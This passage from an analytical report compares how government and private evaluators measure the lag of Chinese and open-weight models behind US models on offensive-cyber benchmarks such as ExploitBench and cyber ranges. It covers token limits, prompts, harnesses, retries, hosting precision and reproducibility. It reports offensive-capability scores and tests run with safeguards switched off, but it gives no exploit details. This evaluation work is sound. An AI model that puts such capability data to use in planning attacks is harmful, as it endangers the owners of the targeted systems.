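CAISI's token limit may be more generous than AISI's, even though the number is smaller. An agent that reads 20 million tokens, most of them repeats, can stay well within CAISI's limit. If AISI counts every token read, the same agent would need about eight times AISI's limit.

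A fixed token limit is also harder on models that write a lot, because they may run out of tokens after fewer actions in a long attack. On Artificial Analysis's general index, V4.1-Flash-1017 produced 210 million tokens, while the median for comparable models was 140 million. ExploitBench avoids part of this problem by limiting the number of messages instead, although that favours models that do more in each message.

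The token limit is unlikely to explain the lag on narrow tasks, given AISI's July check with a 20-fold higher limit. It could still explain the lag on cyber ranges, where a model needs far more steps.

### Prompts and agent harnesses

A small change in the prompt can reorder models. For mathematics, CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three mathematics tests, so losing even five points would have put it last on all three among the models in CAISI's table.

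This effect isn't direct evidence about hacking, but cyber tasks give a model many more chances to misunderstand what the tester wants. Testers can use each developer's recommended prompt to try to show every model at its best, or use one prompt for all of them, which keeps conditions equal but may suit some models better than others. Both choices are reasonable, and they can produce different rankings.

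The agent harness also matters. V4-Pro scored more than six points higher on SWE-Bench Verified in DeepSeek's harness than in CAISI's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that differences in the system prompt, harness and token limit are the likely causes. Because all three differ at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

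*Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, from the security company Wiz, describes a better way to separate a model's effect on results from its agent's. Wiz runs every model in several agents, on tasks that range from finding memory flaws to attacking badly configured cloud services. If one model beats another in every agent, the difference probably comes from the models. If the order changes from one agent to the next, a ranking based on a single agent would have been misleading. The disadvantage is that four models in three agents already need twelve sets of runs, which is practical for short tasks but much less so for cyber ranges on which one run can last a day or more.

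Results can shift even when the model, the benchmark and one of the testers stay the same. In CAISI's own assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, measured as the share of all available milestones reached. In the joint test of K3 later in July, it scored 24.4%. If both scores have the standard error that CAISI gave for the first, 0.9 points, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so something in the set-up probably changed.

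In the first test, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench and switched on AutoNudge, a feature that prompts models to keep working. NIST's account of the joint test doesn't describe the corresponding settings. The three-point difference between GLM-5.2's scores is small compared with the gap between either K3 or GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, but it matters when comparing Chinese models. K3 led GLM-5.2 by about eight points in the joint test, and the lead would be almost eleven points with GLM-5.2's earlier score.

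### The number of attempts

Most of these tests give a model several attempts at each task, but they score the attempts differently. AISI averages the success rate over five attempts on its narrow tasks. Moonshot counts a task as solved if any of up to three attempts succeeds. A model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would average 40% under AISI's rule and about 78% under Moonshot's if allowed three attempts.

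Whether retries count affects which model leads BB Arena. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 17 targets on its first attempt, a result no other model on the site beat. With retries included, it solved 21 and Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 22.

Retries are realistic for an attacker who can test an exploit on a private copy of the program, but less realistic for one attacking a monitored network.

### Where the model runs

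An open-weight model can behave differently on different companies' servers, partly because companies may store its weights at different levels of numerical precision. Storing each weight in eight bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need, but it rounds the numbers more coarsely and can make the answers worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in an eight-bit format called FP8 because Z.ai seems to use that format for its own customers. CAISI then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's scores on two science and mathematics tests.

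Hosts can also differ in their software, settings and filters. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier, a public set of tests, addresses part of this problem by comparing a Kimi model on another company's servers with the same model on Moonshot's own service. Its checks include whether the other company's copy calls tools when it should and in a valid format.

Even a low error rate in tool calls matters because an agent may make hundreds of calls in one attack. If a faulty host corrupted 1% of calls at random, an agent that made 300 calls would avoid errors only about 5% of the time. Most harnesses let the model retry, so an error would usually waste tokens rather than end the run. But a tester with a fixed token limit would record a weaker attack and might attribute the result to the model.

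A poor host would make an open-weight model look further behind than it is. CAISI's hosting is the easiest to check because it downloads the weights and runs them itself. In July, AISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on outside hosts that it doesn't name. Neither body published scores for the same model on a second host, so how much hosting affects their cyber results is unknown.

### The lag estimates together

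Estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier range from three months to ten.

| Source | Date | Model | Domain | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 | Reasoning | Developer's own comparison | 3–6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro | Five domains | Item response theory, against US models | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | Same | About 6* |
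| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Same, cyber tests only | About 4* |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models released January–September 2025 | Cyber | Internal tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | Pairing with similar closed models | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | Index of many benchmarks | 4 on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |
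| AISI | December 2026 | K3.1 Pro | Network attacks | Comparison with Mythos 5 | About 4½–5* |

In the rows with a star, the tester named a comparable model and the figure is the time between the two releases.

CAISI's figure of eight months and AISI's of four to seven don't contradict each other, because they cover different models and domains. CAISI's figure is for V4 across five domains. AISI's is for cyber alone, and both ends of its range come from GLM-5.2, a stronger model that Z.ai released almost two months after V4's preview.

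CAISI's July report explains most of the difference between its earlier estimate and AISI's. It puts GLM-5.2's overall lag at about six months, compared with about eight for V4. GLM-5.2's lag in cyber ability is shorter, at four months, which matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI also changed its benchmarks between the two reports, so the better model may not account for all of the drop from eight months to six.

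The estimates for V4 are also compatible. AISI found it about five months behind on narrow tasks and at least seven months behind on The Last Ones. An average of eight months across several domains is not surprising given those results, especially as two of V4's three weakest tests in CAISI's evaluation did not involve hacking.

Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is longer than CAISI's four months for the older GLM-5.2, largely because of the date at which Epoch starts counting. The longer estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai lost ground. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and count back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so comparing release dates, as AISI does, would make the lag about five months from GPT-5.4, or about four if the two-point difference from GPT-5.5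 is too small to matter. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

Defenders can count from the present to see how old the best freely available capability is. Forecasters should count from the last open-weight release instead, so that they don't include the time since then.

The lag in months also depends on how testers convert scores into time. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Converting eight points into time at that pace would give about twice Epoch's lag. Part of the reason is that Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up allows for chance, while the eight-point gap doesn't.

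### What another tester would need

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact model, the tasks and the test conditions. The table shows, for three of the main assessments, how much of this each one provides.

| Information | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | AISI in July | Joint test of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | CAISI's servers, in FP8 | Outside hosts, not named | Hosted service, few details |
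| Agent harness | Inspect's ReAct agent | Not described | Not described |
| Token or message limit | Stated for each agent benchmark | Stated | Stated for the range only |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | 5 on narrow tasks, 10 on the range | 10 on the range |
| US or closed models' safeguards | System-level safeguards off for capability tests | Not stated | System-level safeguards off |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors | Lowest and highest range runs | 95% intervals for ExploitBench |
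| Access to cyber tasks | Public | Private | ExploitBench public, range private |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment is the easiest to repeat. Someone with enough computing power could download the same weights, use the same public agent and run both cyber benchmarks. They would have to guess how many attempts CAISI made at each task, but if CAISI averaged the attempts, that number affects the margin of error more than the expected score.

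AISI's tests are harder to repeat mainly because the tasks are private. AISI could release a few retired tasks along with complete records of what the models did. Other researchers could then check the harness and the scoring without weakening the tests still in use. AISI could also lend a range to another trusted tester, such as CAISI, as it apparently did in some form for the joint K3 assessment.

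Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison of two K3.1 Pro versions because the company released only one of them. They also can't obtain the tasks in two of Artificial Analysis's three cyber benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis tests many companies' models itself, so its ranking doesn't depend on scores that each developer chose to publish.

Even if a lag estimate were perfectly documented, other researchers could reliably repeat only the Chinese half of the comparison. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it again in five years. But the US models in CAISI's comparison ran without their system-level safeguards, in versions that ordinary researchers can't obtain, and their developers may withdraw them at any time.
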